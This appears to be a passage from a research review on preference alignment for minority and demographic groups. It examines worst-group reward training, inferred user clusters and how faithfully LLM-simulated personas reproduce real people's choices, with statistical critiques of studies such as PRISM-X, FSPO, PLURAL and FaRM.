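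On the filtered PRISM data, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 65.3% accuracy without using the clusters and 68.1% with 16 scores from the user's own history and 8 from similar users. An ordinary pooled reward model reached 63.3%, and PAL 56.7%. Using 32 of the user's own scores and none from similar users gave 67.7%, so most of the improvement came from averaging more scores. Using only similar users' scores gave 57.7%, well below the pooled model. If the clusters were communities with shared values, one would expect similar users' scores to give higher accuracy.

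P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the clusters, which held between 18 and 930 samples, but chance could account for that whole range. If the true accuracy were 65% everywhere, a cluster with the median 105 samples would have a standard error of 4.7 points, and the actual standard deviation across clusters was 4.0 points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reasonably describe the performance as stable, but a small group could still be badly served, because the standard error for a cluster of 18 samples is 11 points.

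The clusters are also probably not groups of people. P-GenRM writes a new description for each question, so one person may fall into different clusters when asking about religion and about cooking. This is a sensible way to predict choices, but it leaves no fixed set of people to protect. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 50 clusters as a compromise, because more clusters added little information and required more computation. K-means would have returned 50 clusters even if tastes had no natural divisions.

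If everybody is a nearly even mixture of two of PAL's prototypes, no actual person is at either extreme. A max-min rule applied to the prototypes would protect someone who doesn't exist, like the persona who wants every answer in rhyme. Eldagla and colleagues point out a related ambiguity in their own model, which builds each reward from several base rewards. Replacing the base rewards with other combinations of them and adjusting everyone's weights to match can give the same predictions, so the data can't be used to determine which set of "types" is the real one.

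Errors in the data can also create patterns. While preparing a comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, another method that gives each user a mixture of base rewards, formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could tell them apart by stray brackets and quotation marks. After they corrected this, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

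An inferred cluster is thus a construction until it passes two tests. It should reappear when researchers repeat the clustering on other choices by the same people, and predict those people's choices on new subjects better than a random group of the same size would. Even a cluster that passes may be a real minority defined by a trait such as a liking for bullet points, and few people would think its members need protection.

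### Which groups should count

The best defense of demographic labels is that predicting taste was never their main purpose. Discrimination law in many countries names characteristics such as age, sex, race and religion. A person can know that she belongs to such a group, point to a published result and complain to a regulator, but she wouldn't know which constructed cluster she belongs to. Recorded groups are also harder to manipulate, because a developer who is allowed to redraw the clusters after seeing the results can probably find a set on which the model looks fair.

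People who have faced exclusion because of their race or religion can have a common interest in how a model treats them without agreeing about anything. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a certain dialect, it harms them just as much whether or not they prefer the same kinds of answers. This is a reason to measure the quality of the service each group receives, which is different from how well a reward model predicts the group's choices.

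Averages can also hide large differences on particular subjects. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which LGBTQ people tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other raters did, and they expect group labels to help more when the texts are about those groups. Suppose 2% of comments are about a group, and its members are 40 points more likely than others to call those comments harmful but rate the rest the same way. The average difference over all comments is then 0.8 points, and a regression on the full data set would show almost no effect of membership.

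Some demographic differences appear even in general conversation. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversations on subjects of their choice. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

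These results are a good reason to include age in a test, but rankings can exaggerate differences in preference. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in people's preferences could move a model several places. The conversations also gave people few chances to disagree about values. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties.

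The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different failures. Worst-group scores over recorded groups can show whether a model treats a historically excluded group badly, if the test covers the topics where this would happen and includes enough members of the group. But the model could also fail people with unusual values who are spread across those groups, and the scores wouldn't show it.

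To find those people, a developer can use half of each person's choices to identify those the model predicts badly, and the other half to measure how badly it does for them. Using separate choices removes the false gap that comes from selecting people for whom the model did badly by chance. In the age-band example, where accuracy is 80% for most people and 30% for the minority, a 55% cut-off would classify nearly everyone correctly with 33 choices per person, about half of what the median Community Alignment participant supplied. With nine choices, about half of PRISM's median, roughly one in six of the people identified would belong to the majority. Real differences are probably smaller, so a real test would need more choices from each person.

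After finding a badly served minority, someone still has to decide whether its preferences deserve protection. A max-min rule would protect the group whether its members want religious comfort in their grief, answers in rhyme or encouragement to distrust vaccines. For recorded groups, legislatures and courts have at least made part of that decision in public.

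## Whether simulated personas choose as real people do

A researcher who wants to know how well a method serves a recognised group, such as Muslims or people over 70, can recruit members of that group or prompt a language model to choose as a member would. Simulation is far cheaper, but the test then depends on how closely the model's choices match those of real members. If the match is poor, a method can serve the simulated group well without helping the real one.

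### Described tastes and described people

The risk that a simulated persona chooses differently from real people depends on how the persona is described. A style persona is described by a preference, such as "prefers simple answers". The language model only has to follow that instruction, and its choices show whether it did. An identity persona is described by facts about a person, such as "a 70-year-old Buddhist woman from Japan", and the model has to infer what she would prefer. Checking that inference requires comparing the model's choices with those of real people who fit the description.

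The GPT-4 annotators in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments had personas defined by the style of answer they preferred, even when the instruction mentioned a PhD student. Actual PhD students may well prefer simpler answers, but that matters only if someone presents the result as a finding about them.

Researchers who only want a varied set of test users have little reason to give them demographic identities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, gave four models open-ended tasks, such as listing possible harms of a new app. Each model could produce its widest range of answers without demographic prompts, usually when given short invented biographies with details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal.

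### Why matching the average is not enough

An identity persona supports a claim about a real group only if it reproduces the group's choices, how much those choices vary within the group, and how much they differ from other groups' choices. Researchers most often check the average choice, which can be right even when the variation is wrong.

If a group picks the plainer of two answers 60% of the time, every member could be picking it 60% of the time, more or less at random. Or 60% of the members could always pick it while the other 40%, a large minority with a consistent preference, never do. Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish the two cases, because members would repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

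Language models often make a different mistake and give a group's most common answer nearly every time. This would mislead worst-group training. The lowest possible loss for a group that splits 60 to 40 is 0.67, but it falls to zero if all the group's personas pick the majority answer. GR-DPO would then shift weight away from a group that might have had the highest loss among real people.

Personas can also easily get the distances between groups wrong. If 55% of one group and 50% of another choose the plain answer, but their personas do so 50% and 55% of the time, each average is off by only 5 points, yet the personas reverse which group chooses it more often. Exaggerating the distance also matters because, in the theorem behind MaxMin-RLHF, the guaranteed harm from pooling grows with the square of a group's distinctiveness. Personas that double the distance between two groups therefore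 quadruple that harm.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a subgroup's mean judgment as a fundamentally easier target than the full range of its members' judgments, and suggests that this may explain why studies that simulate individuals have had mixed results. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even if a set of personas has a realistic mix of ages, sexes and regions, the personas in each category may still answer differently from their real counterparts.

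### Flattened and exaggerated groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared answers from 2023 models with those of 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some participants wrote about their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see pictures of the border.

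They attribute this to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it, so a passage that mentions a group may well have been written by someone outside it. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which reduces variety. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output made the text incoherent before the answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

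The outsider effect did not appear in judging whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. Choosing between two chatbot answers is probably closer to that task than to writing an essay about one's life. The lack of variety is therefore the more worrying result for preference data.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents in the United States. The table shows the simulated answers relative to the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

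| Measure | Two open models, three surveys | GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.58–3.23 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.39–1.84 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.56–0.91 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.46–4.30 | 7.56 |

The table shows that a recent, strong model can still produce caricatures. This doesn't mean stronger models are worse, since GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

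The inflated correlations leave fewer people with unusual combinations of views. Suppose two yes-or-no questions each split the public evenly, and the answers have a correlation of 0.15. Then 42.5% of people give a liberal answer to one and a conservative answer to the other. If the correlation were 4.65 times as high, only 15% would. Many of the missing people would belong to value minorities that can't be identified from demographic labels.

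Common remedies include more random sampling, an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and a life story for each persona. These lowered the correlations, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. Bang and colleagues found that one open model's personas repeated their answers only 33% to 59% as reliably as people do, whereas noiseless simulated users are too consistent. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, fixed values and fixed departures from the party line, but the errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people.

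Simulated groups can also be too similar to each other. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models a real respondent's demographic record and eight of their survey answers, then had the models predict other answers. The 14 models included GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models preserved group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, and they persisted in larger models.

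To find the source of the simulated differences, Wang, Shan and Ku randomly swapped the demographic records but kept the real answers in place. The predictions showed more group differences when sorted by the false label than by the respondents' true groups, so they depended more on the label than on the person. A simulated panel can therefore reproduce a well-known group difference, which is a common test of validity, while misrepresenting the individuals.

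These findings are compatible with the exaggerated party gap, because party is closely tied to the political questions Bang and colleagues used, and their personas were given none of the respondents' real answers. But together the two studies show that correction is difficult, because a test on simulated Democrats and Republicans would probably overstate the harm of pooling, and one on simulated religious groups could miss it. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) checked whether groups that differ more in real life also differ more when simulated. The answer varied considerably with the task and the model, and persona descriptions that worked in one domain did not reliably work in another.

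An older result helps explain this. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier found that persona descriptions improved predictions more when the described traits were more closely related to the answers. At best, a model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the human answers could explain. Identity personas thus add little when identity has little effect on the answers, as in most judgments of texts. Models now tend to exaggerate the effect of identity where it is strong, as with party and politics.

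### The same people and their simulated twins

Surveys can show whether personas' opinions match those of real people, but a preference method needs data on which answers people would choose. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared participants' choices with those of users simulated from the participants' profiles. In September 2025, about two years after the original study, they brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants. The returning participants were born in 52 countries, though 42% came from Britain or the United States.

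Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The original model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The personal model learned from the same data, but also learned a code for each participant.
- The prompted model was an original Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that received either the participant's demographics or those plus a summary of their preferences by GPT-4o.

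Each participant's code is a weighted mix of shared components, much like a person's ideal point in PAL, and training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together. The loss on each comparison is α times the DPO loss with the participant's own code, plus 1 − α times the DPO loss with a generic code, so that the model also works for new users. None of the four models optimizes for the worst-off group, so the experiment can test simulated users but not worst-group training.

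Participants talked to all four models at once about four subjects: a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They chose a favourite after the first answers, continued the conversations for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models.

| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to the original | Rating out of 100, relative to the original |
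|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, but tailoring the training to each person added little. People ranked the personal and pooled models first at rates that did not differ significantly.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, giving it the person's demographics, self-description and statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and then ranked the models. In a second, it held its own conversations before ranking the models, and in a third it did the same but started from the person's actual opening message. The researchers compared rankings from 1,855 trials.

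| Simulated user | Order of the four models | Correlation with people's overall preferences | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the person's conversations | Top two swapped | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| Holds its own conversations | Same as people's | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| Starts from the person's message | Bottom two swapped | 0.95 | about 32% |

A random guess would pick a person's favourite model 25% of the time. The upper reference is 68.8%, the share of trials in which people ranked their highest-rated model first. This reference is a little strict for simulated users who held their own conversations, since a person might also choose differently after a second set of conversations.

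More damagingly, the simulated users who held their own conversations identified individual favourites no better than someone who always named the personal model, the most popular one. They were right 32.3% of the time, and the odds in the first table imply that people ranked the personal model first about a third of the time.

Even a style persona that people write for themselves is a poor guide to what they will choose, probably because these statements leave out much of what determines a choice. For example, each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, but few people would mention length in their statement. Outdated profiles are unlikely to be the reason, because 92% of participants said their old statement still reflected their preferences.

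The simulated users also had a strong bias towards whichever model came first. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. Among real people, the share ranged from 23.2% to 28.6% across the four positions. The order was random, so the bias largely evened out over 1,855 trials, but it would add a lot of noise to the results for a small group.

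The simulated users' choice of topics matters more for minorities. They tended towards general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration, subjects on which groups are likely to differ. The simulated users were also much more alike than real people were, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. On a scale from 1 to 10, they scored 3.4 for flattery and easy agreement, compared with 1.2 for real people. The chatbots also gave them more opinionated and more sycophantic answers than they gave real people, so simulating the users changes the answers being judged as well as who judges them.

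Kirk, Liu and colleagues assess the simulated users across the whole sample and by subject of conversation, so their results don't show how well the simulated users represented minorities. The sample was also too small to measure this precisely for small groups, since it included only eight Muslims, four Indigenous people and two Hindus. Eight people supply at most 32 trials, which would give the accuracy of their simulated twins a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Better simulators may match real people's choices more closely, since GPT-4o is now an old model and the researchers describe their method as common but relatively naive.

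### Training on personas and testing on people

Personas can be useful for training even if they don't represent real people. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to adapt its answers to a user based on a few of that user's past choices. All the training users were synthetic. Some had style personas, such as a preference for brief or negative reviews, or for explanations suited to a certain level of education. For general questions, they created 1,500 identity personas, each starting from an age, a gender and a place.

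These starting descriptions often left a choice open. When that happened, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona that would justify the same choice next time. One persona, a 53-year-old North American woman, ended up with an interest in living in a van and a liking for dark humour. The added sentences made the personas far more consistent. Before the additions, the uncertainty in their choices was equivalent to repeating the more likely option 66% of the time, and afterwards it was equivalent to about 97%. But because the added tastes came from random picks, they are not evidence about real women of 53.

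The method doesn't need evidence that simulated personas choose as real people do. Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world falls within their range. A model that has learned to infer thousands of invented tastes from a few choices each may also be able to infer a real person's.

FSPO worked with real people, though less well than with simulated users. Its answers won 87% of comparisons on average across the synthetic tests and 70% with real people. The human study covered only general questions. On those questions, the synthetic win rate against an untrained model was 82.6% for one version of the method and 90.3% for another, while real people preferred FSPO's answers to the same model's 68.2% of the time. No improvement would give a win rate of 50%, so about half of the gain above that level carried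 over to real people.

The 50 real users came from several continents and were evenly split by gender, so they probably included members of some minorities. But Singh and colleagues did not keep the users' demographic details or report results for subgroups, and a group that made up 10% of the sample would have had only five members. The study also avoided questions about values and used harmless ones, such as requests for recommendations. It is good evidence that synthetic users can teach a model to adapt to people's everyday tastes, but it doesn't show whether such training protects a minority.

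An appendix applies the method, FSPO, to PRISM, where many of the questions concern values. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. The 82.8% figure is far above the 68.1% that P-GenRM reached on a filtered version of the same data, and the appendix gives few details of the test, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Simulated personas can be based partly on real people's survey answers. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries and territories. They used language models to turn each respondent's views on how people ought to behave into everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had one response that fitted the respondent's survey answers and one that didn't, which gave about 500,000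 comparisons.

For India, they tested these data against comparisons based on PersonaHub, a large collection of free-form synthetic personas. Each set went through the same writing process, had about 5,000 comparisons, and was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. GPT-5 Mini then scored the trained models' responses to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, each from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between these scores and India's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of culture.

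| Training data | Error for India | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| Survey-based, same amount | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey-based, all Indian data | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The advantage at equal size is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. The PersonaHub set consisted of personas whose text contained "india", a filter that could also include people from Indiana or foreigners interested in Indian history. The survey supplied questions about values as well as answers, so part of the gain may come from training on dilemmas about values, regardless of whose values they are. A control with the same survey questions and invented answers would show how much the real answers contribute.

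The test also measures only an average, and the group is unusual because the GLOBE scores come from middle managers. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the distances between countries and found that their five country-specific models had become nearly alike. The real country profiles were 0.494 apart on average, while the models were 0.089 apart, or 18% of the real distance.

If a model trained for another country is 0.089 away from the Indian one, its error for India is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is still 21% below the original model's. Most of the improvement for India is therefore probably a shift that would bring the model closer to all five countries, and little of it is specific to India. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the synthetic comparisons 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the raw survey answers, so the training data contained differences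 between countries that DPO lost.

People in India and Japan did choose the survey-trained models' responses over the original model's, 72% and 71% of the time, while the 58% in Brazil was not significantly above chance. But these figures come from asking evaluators which response was more typical of their country's values. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which response better matched the evaluators' own values, but left those answers out because the sample was small. The human study, too, therefore tests how well responses match the perceived average. Someone whose values differ from those of most Indians might be worse off with a model that has moved towards the perceived Indian average.

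### Whether a poor simulation can still rank methods

Defenders of simulated users can reply that a developer doesn't need to predict anyone's choices. Choosing between two training methods only requires knowing which is better, and errors about individuals may cancel out. This is a reasonable argument, and a simple model shows when it holds. Let s(m) be the score that real users would give method m, and suppose that simulated users give it

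a · s(m) + b + e(m)

Here b is general leniency, a is how strongly the simulated users respond to real differences, and e(m) is an error specific to the method. If a is positive and e(m) is the same for all methods, the ranking is correct even if the scores are unrealistic. The ranking of two methods is wrong when the difference in e(m) favors the worse method and is larger than a times the real difference between them.

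Personas that exaggerate the distance between groups produce this kind of error, because they make methods that treat groups differently look better than they are. Suppose that giving each group separate answers lowers quality by 3 points, because each group has less data to learn from, and raises it by 2 points through a better fit. The method then lowers quality by 1 point overall. If the personas double the distance between the groups and the gain rises to 4 points, the method appears to raise quality by 1 point.

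PRISM-X offers the best support for the reply, since all three kinds of simulated user came close to people's ranking of the four models. A random order, though, would match people's ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbours one time in six. The correlations are stronger evidence, but they may partly reflect a shared preference for longer answers. The first answers averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the original and 355 for the two trained ones, so ranking the models by length gives the same order, with a tie at the top. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that length influenced people and simulated users about equally.

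Swapping the personal and pooled models in the rankings is the less serious of the two mistakes, because people barely distinguished between them. The simulated users who started from people's own messages also misranked the original and prompted models, even though people clearly preferred the original. The first mistake may still trouble developers of group methods more, because they usually compare variants trained on the same data, as the personal and pooled models were, and the differences between such variants are often small.

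Studies of software agents that perform tasks for customers reach similar conclusions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information, objected less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. The paper still recommends simulation for broad comparisons of models, with separate human tests for any claim about real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing the model that simulated the user shifted the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 points.

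A shift like that does no harm if it is equal for all the methods compared. In worst-group tests, it must also be equal for all groups, because a simulator that is more lenient when playing one group can hide that the group is worst off. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, cites work by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulators were more faithful to some demographic and dialect groups than to others.

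A correct overall ranking can also be wrong for a minority. Suppose 60% of all people prefer method A to method B, but only 20% of a minority group do. Simulated users who ignore identity and choose A 60% of the time would reproduce the overall result, but they would wrongly show the minority preferring A.

Before relying on personas, researchers could ask members of the minority to compare a few existing methods, then check whether the group's personas rank them the same way. If the group really prefers B 80% of the time, 100 independent comparisons would estimate that rate with a standard error of only 4 percentage points. Detecting the smaller differences between variants of one method would take many more comparisons, and researchers would then have much of the human data that the personas were meant to replace.

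## Whether worst-group gains hold up on real groups

Researchers have tested worst-group preference training on human data far less often than on constructed groups. The main test on human data is the second experiment in the paper that introduced group robust preference optimization. That experiment uses survey answers from five countries.

### Five countries' survey answers

Ramesh and colleagues took their data from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, technology, religion and ethnicity. For each question, it records the percentage of people in a country who chose each option. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. They ran the experiment on Gemma-2B, a small open model from 2024.

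The prompt names the country, asks the question and lists the options, and the model replies with a letter. Ramesh and colleagues first trained it to reply with each country's most common answer. They then built preference pairs in which that answer is preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, and trained on these pairs with either ordinary IPO or GR-IPO, five times each. Both versions had the country's name in the prompt, so its presence can't explain a difference between them.

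GR-IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap in loss between the best and worst countries. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model ranks the most common answer above the other option. The paper reports these results only in charts. Their scales show that the worst country's accuracy is between 65% and 80% for both methods, so the gain is less than 15 points.

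The losses are harder to interpret. IPO's target lead here is 50, and the worst country's loss started at 2,500 and ended between 1,400 and 2,200 for both methods. A loss of 1,800 corresponds to a lead of about 7.6, which means training has already multiplied the odds of the chosen letter over the rejected one by about 2,000. Reducing the loss further mostly makes the model more certain of answers it already favours, so accuracy is a better guide to whether a country gained.

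GR-IPO gave extra weight to groups 2 and 5, on which the model was least accurate before preference training. These are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan supplied 28% of the data, more than any other country, so correcting for size alone would have cut its weight to 20%. Worst-group weights should do better than size-based ones here, but the experiment lacks the size-weighted baseline that the paper's simulations include.

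The two training runs differed in their learning rates as well as their group weights. Ramesh and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and GR-IPO's was twice as high as IPO's. They lowered IPO's rate when the average loss stopped improving, and GR-IPO's when the worst group's loss stopped improving. A third run with equal fixed weights and GR-IPO's other settings would show how much of the gain came from the weights.

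The test sets were small, too. Each was a tenth of a country's questions, which gives 71 for Japan and 31 for China, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 5 points for Japan and 8 for China. Averaging over five runs doesn't reduce this error if every run uses the same test questions. The difference between the methods may be more reliable than either accuracy, since both were tested on the same questions.

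Ramesh and colleagues describe the goal as matching each country's whole distribution of answers, but the preference pairs keep only each country's most common answer and leave out everyone who disagreed with it. If 52% of one country and 48% of another say yes to a yes-or-no question, the two countries get opposite pairs, but if the figures are 95% and 55%, they get identical ones.

A higher score can mean a worse model for people who disagree with their country's majority. Suppose a country splits 60 to 40 on every question and the model picks the more common answer 75% of the time. It then agrees with the minority on the other 25%. Raising the model's accuracy to 80% lowers its agreement with the minority to 20%, while average agreement across the country rises only from 55% to 56%.

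The prompt also asks for the "opinion of people in" a country, so the correct reply is a fact about that country, which a Nigerian and a Japanese user could agree on whatever their own views. The experiment shows that worst-group weights can help a model learn about several real populations more evenly, but it doesn't show that people in the worst-served country would prefer the model's answers.

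One remedy is to train on the whole distribution. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) proposes a method that does this, and measures how far a model's beliefs are from a country's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. With Pythia-2.8B, the divergence for the United States was 0.352 under DPO and 0.068 under the new method, and for Pakistan it was 0.328 and 0.083. Plain supervised fine-tuning reached 0.122 for the United States and 0.126 for Pakistan, so DPO did much worse than imitating the data.

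In one example from the paper, the new method's answer expresses a view held by 8% of the group, while supervised fine-tuning favours the view held by 56%. But a single answer is weak evidence of fair representation, because a model that matched the group would express the 8% view in about 8% of its answers.

### Gaps in existing reward models

A worst-group method can help real groups only if ordinary training serves some of them worse than others. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured these differences in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, using nine open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and the ratings that PRISM's participants gave to chatbot answers. For each group, they calculated how often the reward model and the participant ranked two answers in the same order. The gap for an attribute is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among its groups.

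| Attribute | Groups | People in the smallest group | Average gap, in points | Range over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 |
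| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

*PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on PRISM, and it correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of participants who were not in the training data. A model with half a billion parameters did only about three points worse. A gap of 5.9 points between regions is thus about twice the gain from making the model 14 times larger.

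The gap for religion is the least trustworthy, because PRISM has only three Sikh, five Hindu and six folk-religious participants in these data. Even if a reward model agreed with every religious group exactly 64% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 7 points when every comparison is treated as independent, and roughly 11 when each exchange with the chatbots counts as a single comparison. The observed average gap is 11.6 points, barely more than chance could explain.

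By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 2 to 3.5 points for location. Eight of the nine reward models had gaps above 5 points, which is better evidence of a real difference. Li and colleagues also report very small p-values for many of the gaps, as low as 10⁻²⁰ for location, but their test treats comparisons from the same participant as independent. Each participant supplied about 20 exchanges on average, so the true p-values must be larger.

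Other evidence suggests that some groups consistently fare worse. According to *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), the level of agreement varies between reward models, but demographic groups rank in much the same order across models. But a quirk in one sample of people would show up in every model tested on that sample, so this consistency alone can't rule out chance.

Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger reward models are fairer, but the average gaps across all nine attributes give this little support. The 13-billion-parameter model had the largest average gap, 6.6 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model had the smallest, 4.4. The 27-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap for age and the largest for religion.

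All of these models are from earlier generations, but their average gap between real regions is only about a fifth of the gap between constructed groups in the expertise experiment. In that experiment, which used GPT-4 annotators, a single reward model at a 10:1 ratio was 30 points less accurate for the minority than for the majority. Even a perfect worst-group method that made no other region worse could raise the lowest region by only about 6 points before that region caught up with the highest. Value minorities, whom these attributes don't identify, may have more to gain.

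### A repair that equalizes rewards

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps with a method called Fair Reward Modeling, or FaRM. It doesn't train on choices made by members of the groups. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, in at most 50 words. The reward models gave the resulting answers different scores. Non-religious perspectives averaged −6.33, for example, and Muslim ones −7.08. FaRM then trains the reward model to score such answers equally, by minimising

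(1 − λ) · average of (r(x, a) − r(x, b))² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where a and b are answers written for two groups, and ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance between the model's new and old parameters. The first term closes the gaps in reward, and the second limits how much else the model forgets. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

| Measure | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
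| Average agreement gap, in points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Score for easy chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Score for hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Score for safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Score for reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The agreement gaps come from PRISM's real groups, so this is a rare case in which training on simulated groups reduced a measured difference between real ones. But a smaller gap doesn't mean that the worst-served group gained. Suppose a model agrees with one group 66% of the time and with another 60.5%, and damage to the model then moves both rates 44% of the way towards 50%, to 59.0% and 55.9%. The gap falls from 5.5 points to 3.1, the same drop as the Llama model's, even though the model in this example now agrees less with both groups.

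FaRM's first term pushes in that direction, because a model that gives every answer the same score would reduce the term to zero. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for previously underserved groups and sometimes fell slightly for well-served ones. However, their main results table lists only the gap and the general test scores, which all fell. They also tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

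Scoring answers equally doesn't ensure that users are served well. A reward model that gives a religious and a secular answer the same score doesn't favor the answer a religious user wants. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses a standard closer to people's choices, under which a reward model is fair if it predicts the preferences of every demographic group about equally well. A model that predicts every group's preferences equally badly would still meet that standard, but it would do poorly on a worst-group objective.

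### Tests on people's own choices

No one appears to have published a test of MaxMin-RLHF or GR-DPO that uses individual people's choices between chatbot answers and reports results for each real group. Mukherjee and colleagues also used constructed groups to test SharedRep-RLHF. The country experiment by Ramesh and colleagues comes closest, but they derived its preferences from national percentages.

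One reason is a shortage of suitable data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses PRISM to train on more representative panels of raters, notes that public preference data rarely include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's. Representative panels don't replace worst-group training, since a group that makes up 1% of the population would still have only about 1% of the influence.

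Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, did compare a new training method with DPO on real groups, using choices from PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. MixDPO doesn't use group labels. It addresses the possibility that some people hold a preference more strongly than others, by treating DPO's β as a random quantity. The loss on one comparison becomes

−log(average over β of σ(β · h))

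where training also learns how β is distributed. Allowing for small values of β amounts to assuming that some choices were nearly random. A comparison that the model gets badly wrong therefore pulls on it less than it would under DPO.

MixDPO with Pythia-2.8B on PRISM raised the average margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, when every demographic group counted equally. The average margin stayed similar when every comparison counted equally. Imai and colleagues also found that small education groups tended to have below-average margins under DPO in both data sets.

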